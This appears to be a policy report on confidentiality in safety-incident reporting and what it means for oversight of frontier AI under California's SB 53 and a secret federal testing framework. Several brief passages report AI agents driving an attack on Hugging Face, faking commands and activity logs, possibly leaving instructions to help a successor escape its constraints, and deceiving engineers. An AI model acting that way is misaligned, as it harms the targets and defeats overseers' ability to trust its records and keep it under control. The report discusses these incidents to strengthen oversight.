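At first, few companies used the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which protects what they tell the Department of Homeland Security about vital systems. Two months after the programme opened in February 2004, only two companies and two associations had submitted anything (Center for Effective Government's *DHS Receives Few CII Submissions* (2004)). A month later the total was six. The programme's manager thought this was not necessarily bad news, because his office had feared getting too many documents on the first day (Washington Technology's *Private sector responds slowly to DHS info sharing program* (2004)).

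The office had received about 290 submissions by January 2006 (GAO 2006), or roughly 12 a month, compared with the 400 a month that NASA received when its aviation system was new. The comparison is rough, since one submission about a power grid may contain much more than a pilot's account of a single flight. But GAO (2007) also reported that companies still distrusted the department and feared the release of sensitive information.

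Information sharing under the 2015 cybersecurity law grew and then shrank while the law's main protections stayed the same. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency runs an automated system through which companies and agencies exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the address of a malicious website. Participation rose in 2019 and 2020. It then fell from 304 participants in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to an inspector general's report quoted by The Record. The number of attack signs shared fell by 93% over the same period.

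A change in confidentiality can't explain that fall. The agency partly blamed a federal partner that stopped sharing because of security concerns about transferring information, and the inspector general criticized the agency for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors (FedScoop). Companies may also have had little reason to stay. An earlier audit found that the shared information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

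Companies can also share threats outside the automated system. A joint review by inspectors general concluded that sharing under the 2015 law had been adequate, although barriers remained (Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain*). In September 2025, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* found that CISA had met the law's requirements but had no final plan for the automated system after the law expired.

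The public can't read what companies submit under either law, but it knows about the weak participation because auditors with access to the programmes published the totals.

### Hospitals and the 2005 Patient Safety Act

Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can report errors to patient safety organizations, independent bodies that analyse the reports and suggest improvements. Patients' lawyers generally can't obtain the reports through subpoenas or discovery. They can still obtain the medical record, because the Act protects the hospital's analysis of an error but not the original documents about the patient.

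A 2019 federal review found that more than half of acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and that nearly all of those valued it. Congress also wanted to learn from errors nationally, but that part of the programme has struggled, according to *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), by the health department's inspector general. Of 44 organizations that worked with hospitals, only three sent data to the national database in 2022. The database received 200,110 reports that year, while one organization told the inspector general that it collects 500,000 a year.

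Hospitals' mistrust was one of the two main causes. Some feared that the health department would punish them for the errors in the database, even though a contractor removes identifying details before department staff see the data. State courts had also disagreed about how much the Act protects. The other cause was that the organizations gained little from contributing. The database accepts reports only in a standard format that many don't use, and the analysis it produces is too general to help a hospital much.

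The effect on patients is uncertain. In 2008, when the first patient safety organizations began work, 27% of hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, suffered some harm from their care. In 2018 the figure was 25%. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether harm would have been more common without the Act. Studies have found that some of these organizations helped their member hospitals, but there is little research on their combined effect nationally.

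The inspector general could estimate these rates without relying on what hospitals chose to report. The same work showed that hospitals' own systems had missed about half of the harm. Hospitals can't report errors they haven't noticed, even if reports are confidential or mandatory. In a separate 2025 review, HHS OIG found large gaps in compulsory reporting too, with hospitals reporting far fewer events to Medicare and state authorities than those bodies expected.

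Patient advocates told the inspector general that hospitals may be using the Act to avoid accountability, for instance by reporting an error to a safety organization only to keep it from the patient's family. The inspector general did not establish how often this happens. In March 2026 the inspector general recorded that the department had acted on its advice to clarify how the database protects hospitals' information, but it is too early to know whether more hospitals will share information.

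### Crash reports with the story blacked out

Since 2021 NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, has required carmakers to report crashes that hurt or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow, if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. Because reporting is mandatory, confidentiality mainly affects what the public learns.

Tesla files about 85% of these reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, and redacts 99.9% of its narratives, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the system was designed for the road where the crash happened. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Tesla's large share of the reports doesn't prove that its cars are more dangerous, because its drivers probably cover more miles with the software on.

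Tesla argues that competitors could use the details to judge how well each version of its software works (Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*). The argument largely succeeded in the *Washington Post*'s lawsuit. The other carmakers' openness suggests that publishing a narrative needn't do much damage, although Tesla may have more to lose because far more of its reports would become public.

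Confidentiality hasn't ensured prompt reporting. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla because the company had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). In its response, Tesla asked the agency to let the information it had marked confidential stay that way "in perpetuity".

Journalists have still learned a good deal from the details Tesla does not redact, such as the city, month, vehicle model and time of the crash. Lambert compares these with police and press accounts, and has identified fatal crashes that local news had covered as ordinary accidents. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped.

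Some of Tesla's robotaxi reports include a public narrative. One describes a car that drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour, after which a passenger reportedly sought medical care (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). Details like these can change who seems responsible. For example, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla's filings classified one crash as a collision involving a remote operator, but someone who saw only the total number of robotaxi crashes might have blamed the software.

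People can also draw stronger conclusions from partial data than it supports. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from the critical newsletter Motorhead (2026), combines NHTSA's crash reports with Tesla's own mileage figures and argues that the driver-assistance software is getting worse. But city driving, which is more complex, made up a growing share of the miles. While the software versions stay secret, readers can't separate the effect of that change from the effect of a faulty update.

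Publication hasn't stopped carmakers from reporting when the law requires it. In 2008 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the government couldn't withhold key "early warning" data on major accidents, which gave journalists and consumer groups access to it (Automotive Fleet's *Appeals Court Rules Government Can't Withhold Car Accident Data from Public* (2008)). In 2026, NHTSA's investigation summaries still had a column for early-warning reports.

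NHTSA also publishes its own reasoning. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes a suspected defect in about 3.2 million Teslas, whose software may fail to detect that its view of the road is impaired and so fail to warn the driver. The public also knew that NHTSA had questioned Tesla about its Cybercab, even though the public copy of Tesla's answers to 21 questions in November 2026 contained no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

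### Which findings apply to frontier AI

California's SB 53 offers developers secrecy, but it lacks several things that accompanied secrecy elsewhere.

| Programme | Who reports | Protection besides secrecy | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | Individuals, voluntarily | No fine or suspension for most accidental violations | Anonymized reports and public accident investigations |
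| Nuclear institute | All nuclear utilities | None from the regulator | The NRC's own inspection reports |
| Cybersecurity programmes | Companies, voluntarily | Limits on lawsuits | Auditors' published totals |
| Patient safety organizations | Hospitals, voluntarily | Reports generally barred from lawsuits | Medical records and independent estimates of harm |
| Driver-assistance crashes | Carmakers, by law | None | Unredacted fields, police and press accounts |
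| SB 53 incident reports | Frontier developers, by law | None | Anonymized annual totals |

Aviation's record is weak evidence that secrecy alone would make AI companies candid, because pilots also received immunity and reported to an agency that couldn't punish them. A developer that reports to Cal OES gets no immunity, and Cal OES can pass the report to other state agencies. Extending immunity to developers would go well beyond the aviation model, which forgives individuals for unintentional mistakes and doesn't cover accidents. An engineer at an AI company is more comparable to a pilot than the company is. SB 53 protects some engineers from retaliation by their employer, the threat they are most likely to fear.

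Anonymity is also harder to provide in AI. NASA can remove an airline's name from one report among 100,000, and readers will struggle to guess it. But only a few companies train frontier models, so removing a developer's name may not hide who filed a report. It may therefore not be possible to publish detailed anonymized reports about AI, which are the most useful thing the public gets from aviation reporting.

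Small numbers also make it difficult to measure improvement. If reports arrive independently, chance alone will typically make two years' totals differ by about the square root of their sum. NASA received 95,509 reports in 2022 and 106,087 in 2023, an increase of 10,578, while chance would typically account for a difference of only about 450. If California received 10 AI incident reports one year and 15 the next, the increase would be 50%, but chance alone would typically produce that difference of five (√25). Officials could collect annual totals for years without learning whether a confidentiality guarantee had made any difference. They would learn more by examining how complete each report was.

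In aviation, secrecy mostly covers near misses. When an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its findings, and the pilots can't use NASA's reporting system to escape a penalty. SB 53's exemption applies equally to a report about a model that killed someone and a report about a near miss. No public body is responsible for investigating AI accidents and publishing the results. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine.

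The failures in cybersecurity and health care are easier to apply to AI. Both involved voluntary sharing with government programmes under statutory promises of secrecy, and both suffered when contributors distrusted the recipient or got little in return. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, depends on the same 2015 law. But with frontier AI, federal officials need the trust of only a handful of companies instead of thousands of hospitals. CAISI's testers can also offer something useful in return by reporting flaws that the developer hasn't found.

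Like frontier AI, nuclear power involved a small group of companies that could all suffer from one company's accident. But most nuclear utilities served separate regions and could share their methods with little risk, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Reactors also change slowly enough for inspectors to compare one year with the next. A private institute set up by AI developers would be safer as an addition to public oversight, as the nuclear institute was, than as a replacement for it.

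The crash reports are the closest match for AI because a few companies must file them by law, the product changes with each software update, and the manufacturer holds most of the evidence. They show that a date, a place and a short description can help outsiders without revealing how the software works. SB 53 keeps even those facts secret. But publishing them would achieve less for AI than it has for cars, because a journalist can check a company's account of a fatal crash against wreckage, witnesses and a police report, while the company may hold the only records of a model deceiving its engineers.

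## Can legislators and the public tell whether oversight works?

Oversight works if it makes serious harm from AI less likely, but nobody can observe a disaster that didn't happen. Outsiders can get closer to an answer by asking four narrower questions:

- Did the agency get the information it was owed?
- What did it find?
- What did it do about its findings?
- Did the risk fall?

If a year passes with no AI disaster, the agency may have read a worrying report and pressed a developer to fix a model, or it may have received no reports and been lucky. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the agency received, found and did.

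The public can answer parts of these questions for SB 53 but very few for the White House framework. Legislators usually know only slightly more, although a congressional committee has the power to find out.

### What people can check in California

Anyone can check whether a large developer has posted its safety framework and published a transparency report with its latest model, but outsiders can't check whether it filed its incident reports or internal-use summaries. The public and state legislators will get Cal OES's annual totals, but they won't know how many reports the agency should have received. Even Cal OES can't be sure it has every required report, because SB 53 gives it no express power to search a company's files for unreported incidents.

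Cal OES appears to have publicly stated a conclusion on only one named incident, the Hugging Face hack, and legislators had to hold a hearing to get it. It doesn't appear to have said whether METR's later evidence of faked activity logs changed that conclusion.

The public can see when the Attorney General sues a developer, but a private warning from Cal OES might leave no public trace. People can learn more about how the agency is set up for the job. A reporter who requested its staffing plans, which SB 53 doesn't exempt, might discover that nobody who reads the reports has worked on AI. That would be good evidence of weak oversight and wouldn't reveal any developer's secrets.

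It is much harder to tell whether the risk has fallen. A higher incident count could mean that models became more dangerous or that developers became more honest about them.

### What people can check in Washington

The White House framework is voluntary, so its success depends on whether the companies with the most dangerous models choose to submit them. The public doesn't know which models the government has designated for review or which companies take part. People could read some of what federal testers found until June 2026, when officials told CAISI to pause its public reports.

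Federal action is easier to see because customers notice when a model disappears, as two Anthropic models did after the Commerce Department's June directive. The department had cited an undisclosed security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. Outsiders could see how drastic the response was but couldn't judge whether the danger justified it.

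Journalists have the same difficulty with official statements. Justin Hendrix, editor of the nonprofit news site Tech Policy Press, stated in evidence for Protect Democracy's FOIA lawsuit that reporters can't check what officials say about the framework against its text, or tell readers which companies it covers (*Declaration of Justin Hendrix*, 2026). His site had covered classified programmes before, but never a case where a few private parties had special access to the details of an unclassified regulatory system.

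Government reviewers might never see a model that a company doesn't plan to release, because Executive Order 14409 ties the government's access to a planned release. The model that mainly drove the Hugging Face hack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Without the framework's text, the public can't check whether it deals with this problem.

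| | SB 53: the public | SB 53: state legislators | Federal framework: the public | Federal framework: Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agency get what it was owed? | Can check published documents but not private reports | The same, unless an agency shares reports | Doesn't know who takes part | A committee could demand a list |
| What did it find? | Anonymized annual totals | The same totals, plus answers at hearings | Little since CAISI's pause | A committee could demand the findings |
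| What did it do? | Lawsuits, and agency records that no exemption covers | The same, plus testimony | Restrictions on models, without full reasons | A committee could demand the reasons |
| Did the risk fall? | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell without the other answers |

### A state senator's evidence

California state senator Josh Becker told the same court how the secrecy affected his work. He signed *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026) on 30 August, when the Legislature was about to vote on SB 813, which would create a state commission on AI standards and a process for designating organisations to independently assess the safety of AI systems. Developers could choose whether to seek certification.

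Those organisations might apply standards for cybersecurity, how far models can act on their own, and preventing anyone from copying a model out of a company's systems. Federal reviewers reportedly cover some of the same subjects. Legislators therefore needed to decide whether California's standards should incorporate the federal ones, add to them or depart from them. Becker swore that they couldn't make that decision, because "no member of the Legislature is permitted to read the federal framework."

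He was also worried about pre-emption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. But federal officials have since reportedly argued that state AI laws may be pre-empted, and the Justice Department has intervened in a lawsuit against another state's AI law. Becker's colleagues had to legislate under that threat without being able to compare their bill with the federal rules.

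Becker represents a district where many technology workers live and chairs a committee that examines California's technology economy. After the June directive, constituents asked him whether such a shutdown could happen again and on what criteria, and he couldn't fully answer.

He contrasted this with SB 813, whose text, amendments and committee analyses the Legislature had published. Consumer advocates read an early version and opposed a provision that linked certification to legal liability. They dropped their opposition after legislators removed the provision. Only a small group of companies and officials had a similar chance to find faults in the federal framework.

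Becker had voted for SB 813 and was supporting one side's request for a court order, so he wasn't a neutral witness. He didn't mention whether any California legislator had asked the White House for a copy. The Legislature approved the bill the day after he signed the declaration, so the secrecy didn't stop it from acting. But members had to vote without knowing whether their bill would duplicate or contradict federal standards, and Becker expected the same problem when the state put any new safety law into practice.

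### What Congress can demand

Congress has stronger rights to confidential information than a state legislature does. FOIA's exemptions don't limit what congressional committees can obtain. Congressional investigators can often get even trade secrets, and some confidentiality laws make an explicit exception for committees, according to Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022).

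Other laws can still block access. Barczewski (2024), in *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a legal overview for Congress, notes that FOIA's rule on congressional access doesn't settle whether executive privilege protects a document. The White House could therefore refuse to give a committee the framework by claiming it was a confidential communication with the President's advisers.

Access also depends on who asks. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017), only each house, its committees and subcommittees, and their chairs can conduct oversight. The executive branch must try to accommodate their requests, which they can back with subpoenas and contempt proceedings. Individual members, including a committee's ranking member (its most senior member from the minority party), can only ask. In the past, the executive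 branch had generally given individual members only what the public could get. On that view, a senator acting alone would have no better claim to the framework than Protect Democracy.

Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, fought the opinion. Rapallo (2026), in *How the Senate Should Use the AG Nomination to Reclaim Congress's Authority*, writes that Grassley blocked the nominee to lead the Office of Legal Counsel until the White House said in writing that the opinion wasn't a statement of its policy. A later opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel (2019) accepted that agencies may give individual members' requests "sympathetic consideration", but this doesn't oblige them to answer.

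Rapallo, a former Democratic staff director of the House oversight committee, relies on a 1979 case about a dam, *Murphy v. Department of the Army*. The D.C. Circuit recognized that each member of Congress may request the information needed to legislate, but didn't decide what happens if an agency refuses. The Army had already given an internal memo to the member whose district included the project. The court held that the Army could still withhold the memo from the public as part of its deliberations. Under this ruling, the White House could show senators its framework and still argue that the document is exempt as internal advice.

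A member of the minority can also ask their committee to vote on a subpoena. Representative Summer Lee did this to demand the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, and the committee approved her motion despite its chair's opposition. Rapallo accepts that such motions rarely succeed, and that an agency may resist the subpoena even when they do.

### What members asked for in 2026

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 4 August, but their party was in the minority and they had no power to compel an answer. Their letter, which Sen. Mark Warner's office published, put nine sets of questions to six senior officials. They asked which agencies judge a model's risk, what criteria officials use to impose or lift restrictions, and how a company can challenge a decision.

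They also asked how officials record informal requests for a developer to change a model, and how that recordkeeping complies with FOIA and the Federal Records Act. If nobody makes a written record of a phone call, a committee has none to subpoena, so the answer could determine how much Congress can learn later.

The August letter appears to have received no public reply. In October, two Democratic senators were still pressing the administration, this time about the industry's influence on the unreleased framework (Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

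House Democrats gave OpenAI until 24 August to answer 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted AI companies' chief executives to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. Letters to OpenAI and Anthropic calling for hearings had 51 signatures (Stanciuc, 2026, in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*).

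Senators from both parties, including members of a Homeland Security subcommittee, sent OpenAI separate inquiries about the Hugging Face breach in September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026; Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). Full answers would have helped Congress understand the breach but would have revealed more about OpenAI than about the agencies meant to oversee it.

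### What has changed since the elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers plan to investigate. In late November, members of both parties were demanding answers about the chip company Nvidia, including its compliance with export controls and the reinstatement of its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

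Nvidia also dominated the hearings in the first week of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December. His department issued the June directive and runs CAISI, so senators could ask him about AI testing then. As of 5 December, there appear to be no reports of a congressional hearing or briefing on the testing framework since the elections.

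Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI safety caucus on 19 November. They plan to invite developers, independent experts and government officials to brief lawmakers (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). A caucus can't issue subpoenas, so its members will learn only what those speakers are willing to tell them.

Congress could also replace the framework. Hashim and colleagues describe three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, the only one with a Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators would learn far more than CAISI's testers do now, but legislators would still need a way to find out what they learned. Most of the Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, so the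 new Congress will depend on its existing powers until then.

### Five developers and seven incidents

Imagine that SB 53 covers only five companies: Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier examples, and four invented rivals. Cal OES's annual report states that it reviewed seven critical safety incidents. Here is what really happened:

| Developer | Incidents | Reports filed |
|---|---|---|
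| Larkfield | 4 | 4 |
| Brightmoor | 2 | 2 |
| Castell | 1 | 1 |
| Dunmore | 5 | 0 |
| Elverson | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **7** |

Readers of the annual report see only the number seven. There are 330 ways to divide seven reports among five companies, and in 315 of them at least one company files nothing. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about any particular developer from the total. In this example, they can't tell that Dunmore broke the law five times, because the report would look the same if Dunmore had not broken it at all that year.

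Cal OES could make the report more useful by adding details, but there are so few companies that the details may identify one. If Cal OES disclosed that four incidents involved a model for controlling warehouse robots, and only Larkfield makes one, readers could tell that the incidents were Larkfield's.

Even the total number of reports can reveal how many one company filed. If Brightmoor, Castell, Dunmore and Elverson each announce their counts, and those add up to three, anyone can subtract three from the total of seven and work out that Larkfield filed four. Larkfield found its problems and reported them, yet it now looks like the worst of the five, while Dunmore looks as safe as Elverson.

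A legislator who received all seven reports could see who filed them, but could not see the five that were missing. Cal OES would have a reason to question Dunmore, since Dunmore filed nothing while a competitor filed four. But the agency would still need evidence from inside the company to tell Dunmore's silence from Elverson's. Publishing developers' names would therefore help people compare filed reports, but would not by itself expose a company that filed none.

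### Does secrecy protect a weak regulator?

Critics worry that secrecy protects the agency as well as the companies. If nobody else sees the reports it receives, an agency can hide that it lacks the staff to read them or that it has been too friendly to the industry. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the government is applying the federal framework in secret under "unknown legal authorities", while two leading AI companies are reportedly preparing some of the largest stock market listings in history. A favourable review could be worth a great deal to a company preparing to list.

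There is no public proof of such favouritism. Hendrix did not allege any, and told the court only that journalists cannot find out whether it happened. The June directive shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, which makes it harder to argue that officials simply do what large developers want. Officials may still have favoured some companies over others, but nobody outside the process can compare how they treated Anthropic with how they treated its rivals.

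The groups that asked President Trump to publish the framework warned that a lack of accountability would probably lead to "a loss of public trust" (Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They also wanted the administration to include Congress. Their concern applies even if the reviewers are doing their job well, because the public has no evidence that they are.

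In California, secrecy conflicts with one of SB 53's aims, because the Legislature's findings present transparency partly as a way to give policymakers better evidence. Cal OES can learn from incident reports, but it can't pass laws. If the Legislature receives only totals, it will have little evidence for deciding whether to change the reporting threshold or require audits. Researchers who might spot a pattern across several incidents will have even less evidence.

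People don't need technical training to assess whether there are specialists evaluating the models, how many models they tested or what they did about a failure. Defenders of secrecy can argue that the public doesn't need to read the reports because it can rely on experts. Most citizens couldn't judge whether a safeguard against biological weapons is adequate, just as most airline passengers couldn't judge the design of a flight control system. This is a good argument for letting specialists evaluate the models, but a less convincing one for hiding basic facts about their work.

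Jake Taylor, who helped to establish CAISI, says testing standards don't need to be secret. According to Hendrix's summary of his article, he argues that the benefits of trusted, independent standards outweigh any risk of disclosing them to adversaries. His government experience gives his view some weight, but he may not know what is in the classified benchmarks.

Courts and the Attorney General can also act without public access to the reports. California sued OpenAI even though the company had filed no incident report, but the hack was already famous by then. The Attorney General could more easily overlook an incident that Cal OES misjudged and nobody else knew about. Courts are even more limited because they only consider disputes that people bring to them.

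The most persuasive argument for confidentiality is that publication can help attackers. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), AI companies confirmed on 5 December 2026 that they had found important flaws in encryption and were working with the Trump administration to address them. Describing how to exploit those flaws before anyone could fix them would be dangerous.

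The same episode also shows that saying too little can do harm. Caputo and colleagues report that a week of conflicting warnings had already unsettled financial markets. The companies and the government then released statements to calm people, without publishing a method of attack. Officials could similarly announce that they had reviewed a model, or what action they took, without helping anyone misuse it.

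### What people can learn from other sources

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what safeguards it has. A card can mention that CAISI or another government body tested the model, which gives the public some evidence about what that agency received. If the company quotes the agency's findings, readers learn a little more. But the company chooses what to include and has an obvious reason to leave out a bad result. A system card also can't show whether officials asked for changes that the company refused to make. The prototype in the Hugging Face hack would not normally have had a card, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it.

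An outside investigation can reveal much more about an incident. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had shared. About 7% of the records they evaluated contained some faked commands. The investigators had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of this material.

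The public could use these findings to question Cal OES's decision about the reporting threshold. The findings don't show what Cal OES or any federal agency knew, because METR wasn't investigating the government.

OpenAI limited what the researchers could examine and could also remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of the scope and terms of their work. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 quotations of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version.

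METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. METR acknowledges that this affected its judgment when drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator who needs a company's permission to return has a reason to be gentle with it, and so does a government that relies on voluntary testing.

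OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR hadn't seen it beforehand and didn't check its claims, and OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR later said a thorough investigation would need the ability to run the models involved, complete records, interviews with staff and searches of the training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Such an investigation would explain the models' behaviour much better, but it would expose a regulator's mistakes only if the investigators could also question officials and read their files.

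Whistleblowers are better placed to reveal whether a company reported everything it should have, which totals can't show. An engineer at Dunmore would know about its five hidden incidents. But the engineer probably wouldn't know whether Cal OES had asked about them, and might lose SB 53's protection by going to a newspaper instead of one of the recipients named in the law.

A whistleblower inside the government could reveal much more about the regulator, such as a warning that managers ignored. That person would have to leave out classified information and companies' trade secrets, because disclosing either can be a crime. Leaks have already revealed parts of the federal framework and the instruction to CAISI to stop publishing. Hendrix calls anonymous accounts of confidential documents a "poor and legally fraught substitute" for the documents. Readers can't check what a source left out,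 or whether an official leaked something to win an argument with another agency.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI could produce stronger evidence, because witnesses would testify under oath. The internal documents the state obtains might include OpenAI's messages to Cal OES or federal officials. OpenAI may want to introduce those messages itself, for instance to show that the government knew about a risk and raised no objection.

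The court will decide whether OpenAI broke the law, not whether Cal OES did its job. The Attorney General represents the state and has little reason to draw attention to another state agency's failures. If the two sides settle early, the public may never see most of the evidence.

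## Which rules could protect real secrets and still expose the regulator to scrutiny?

Much of what outsiders need to judge a regulator is in its own rules, decisions and records of how it handled the reports it received. Publishing these does developers little harm, so it should seldom discourage them from taking part in voluntary testing. Proposals to make public the companies' own material are harder to combine with such testing.

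### Publishing the rules and the agreements

An agency could publish its testing procedures and a standard agreement, and put each company's details, such as the names of unreleased models, in a confidential annex. Outsiders would then know what testers may publish, whether a company can edit their reports and how long the secrecy lasts.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already keeps the identities of many chemicals confidential while making public how it decides which ones qualify. The rule, reproduced by J. J. Keller, specifies which claims the agency must review and who makes the final decision. In AI, the UK government has published its memorandum with Google DeepMind. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. They accept that the scope of an assessment must often stay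 confidential, but want the public to know who carried it out, when, why and how.

The White House could publish any material change to a seven-page document within 30 days, as California already requires large developers to do for their safety frameworks. That would answer any officials who object that AI changes too fast for published rules. If officials worry that companies would design models to stay just below a published threshold, that would justify withholding the threshold, but not the rest of the procedure.

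Developers would probably still volunteer, because the government would be publishing its own terms. A company that negotiated unusually good terms might object to rivals seeing them, but the public has an interest in knowing about such favours.

The agency's working records should stay open too. California's technology department publishes a yearly report on state agencies' use of high-risk automated systems, and its first report found none. According to a commentary in CalMatters (2026), a request for the underlying data produced one spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency, and no evidence that the department had inquired further. The request exposed a weak check without revealing any company's secrets.

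### Making companies justify each secret

In 2016 Congress reformed the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals, partly to stop companies from claiming secrecy without giving reasons. The EPA must now review every claim to hide the identity of a chemical that is on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that companies have to justify. It has 90 days to decide. According to the EPA, if it rejects a claim, it must explain why in writing, and the company can appeal to a federal court. Approved claims have expiry dates, which the agency publishes.

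EPA's first published figures, reproduced by National Law Review, showed that it rejected very few confidentiality claims. Its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* show that it has since become much stricter.

| Decision | First published figures | June 2016 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in full | 523 (91%) | 6,483 (61%) |
| Approved in part | 34 (6%) | 1,168 (11%) |
| Rejected | 15 (3%) | 3,042 (28%) |
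| **Total** | **572** | **10,693** |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because in 2021 the EPA began counting most submissions covering several chemicals as several cases. Still, by 2025 it had rejected at least one claim in nearly two-fifths of the cases it decided. Some companies may have had real secrets and explained them badly, but many seem to claim more secrecy than they can defend.

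The reform's main drawback is the work it creates. In the 2025 figures, 17,364 cases were still under review, almost as many as the EPA had closed in nearly nine years. An AI agency would have far fewer claims to check, since only a handful of companies train frontier models. But it would need to explain its decisions better than the EPA did at first. EDF, an environmental group, complained that the EPA had justified 608 approvals with the same sentence, so readers couldn't tell what kind of information it had agreed to hide.

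When the EPA agrees to keep a chemical's identity secret, it also gives the chemical a code and a generic name. An AI agency could give each incident a code, so readers could follow the incident from the first report to the agency's decision without learning the developer's name.

A developer that shares information voluntarily may be willing to explain its confidentiality claims, but not to risk officials rejecting them once they have the document. The agency could reduce that risk by ruling on a claim from a description, before the developer hands anything over. Developers would more readily accept expiry dates on confidentiality if the dates depended on events, such as a model's launch.

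### Releasing information once a flaw is fixed

Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often give its maker a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix it before they publish the details. An AI agency could similarly publish a test report once the developer has fixed the flaw. After CAISI found problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025, the companies publicly described the resulting improvements, so disclosure after a repair is possible.

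It is harder to decide when to publish if the developer doesn't fix the flaw. Always waiting for the repair would let a slow developer keep the report secret indefinitely, but publishing on a fixed date might mean releasing a working attack. A sensible compromise would be for the agency to announce on the fixed date that a serious flaw exists and how long it and the developer have known about it, but to withhold the method of attack until the repair. Some information, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, should stay secret even after the repair.

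Releasing developers' documents after a delay could discourage voluntary sharing. In the earlier invented example, Larkfield gained $1.4 million by sharing its full assessment under a guarantee and $1.1 million by sharing only a summary. If the full assessment's eventual publication cost Larkfield more than the $300,000 difference, it would send the summary instead. A voluntary programme might therefore do better to promise to release the agency's findings after a delay, but not the developer's documents.

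### Giving selected researchers access

If an agency releases a document under FOIA, it must release it to anyone who asks, including competitors of the company that supplied it. *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (Morten, 2023) proposes that agencies instead share secrets with selected people, in "bounded gardens". Researchers would apply for access and explain how they planned to use the information. Those the agency accepted would sign contracts that banned commercial use and restricted further sharing. They might have to study the data on the agency's computers, without downloading it. Morten argues that a trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it. Researchers and campaigners usually want to find out whether a product is dangerous, which they can do without destroying that value.

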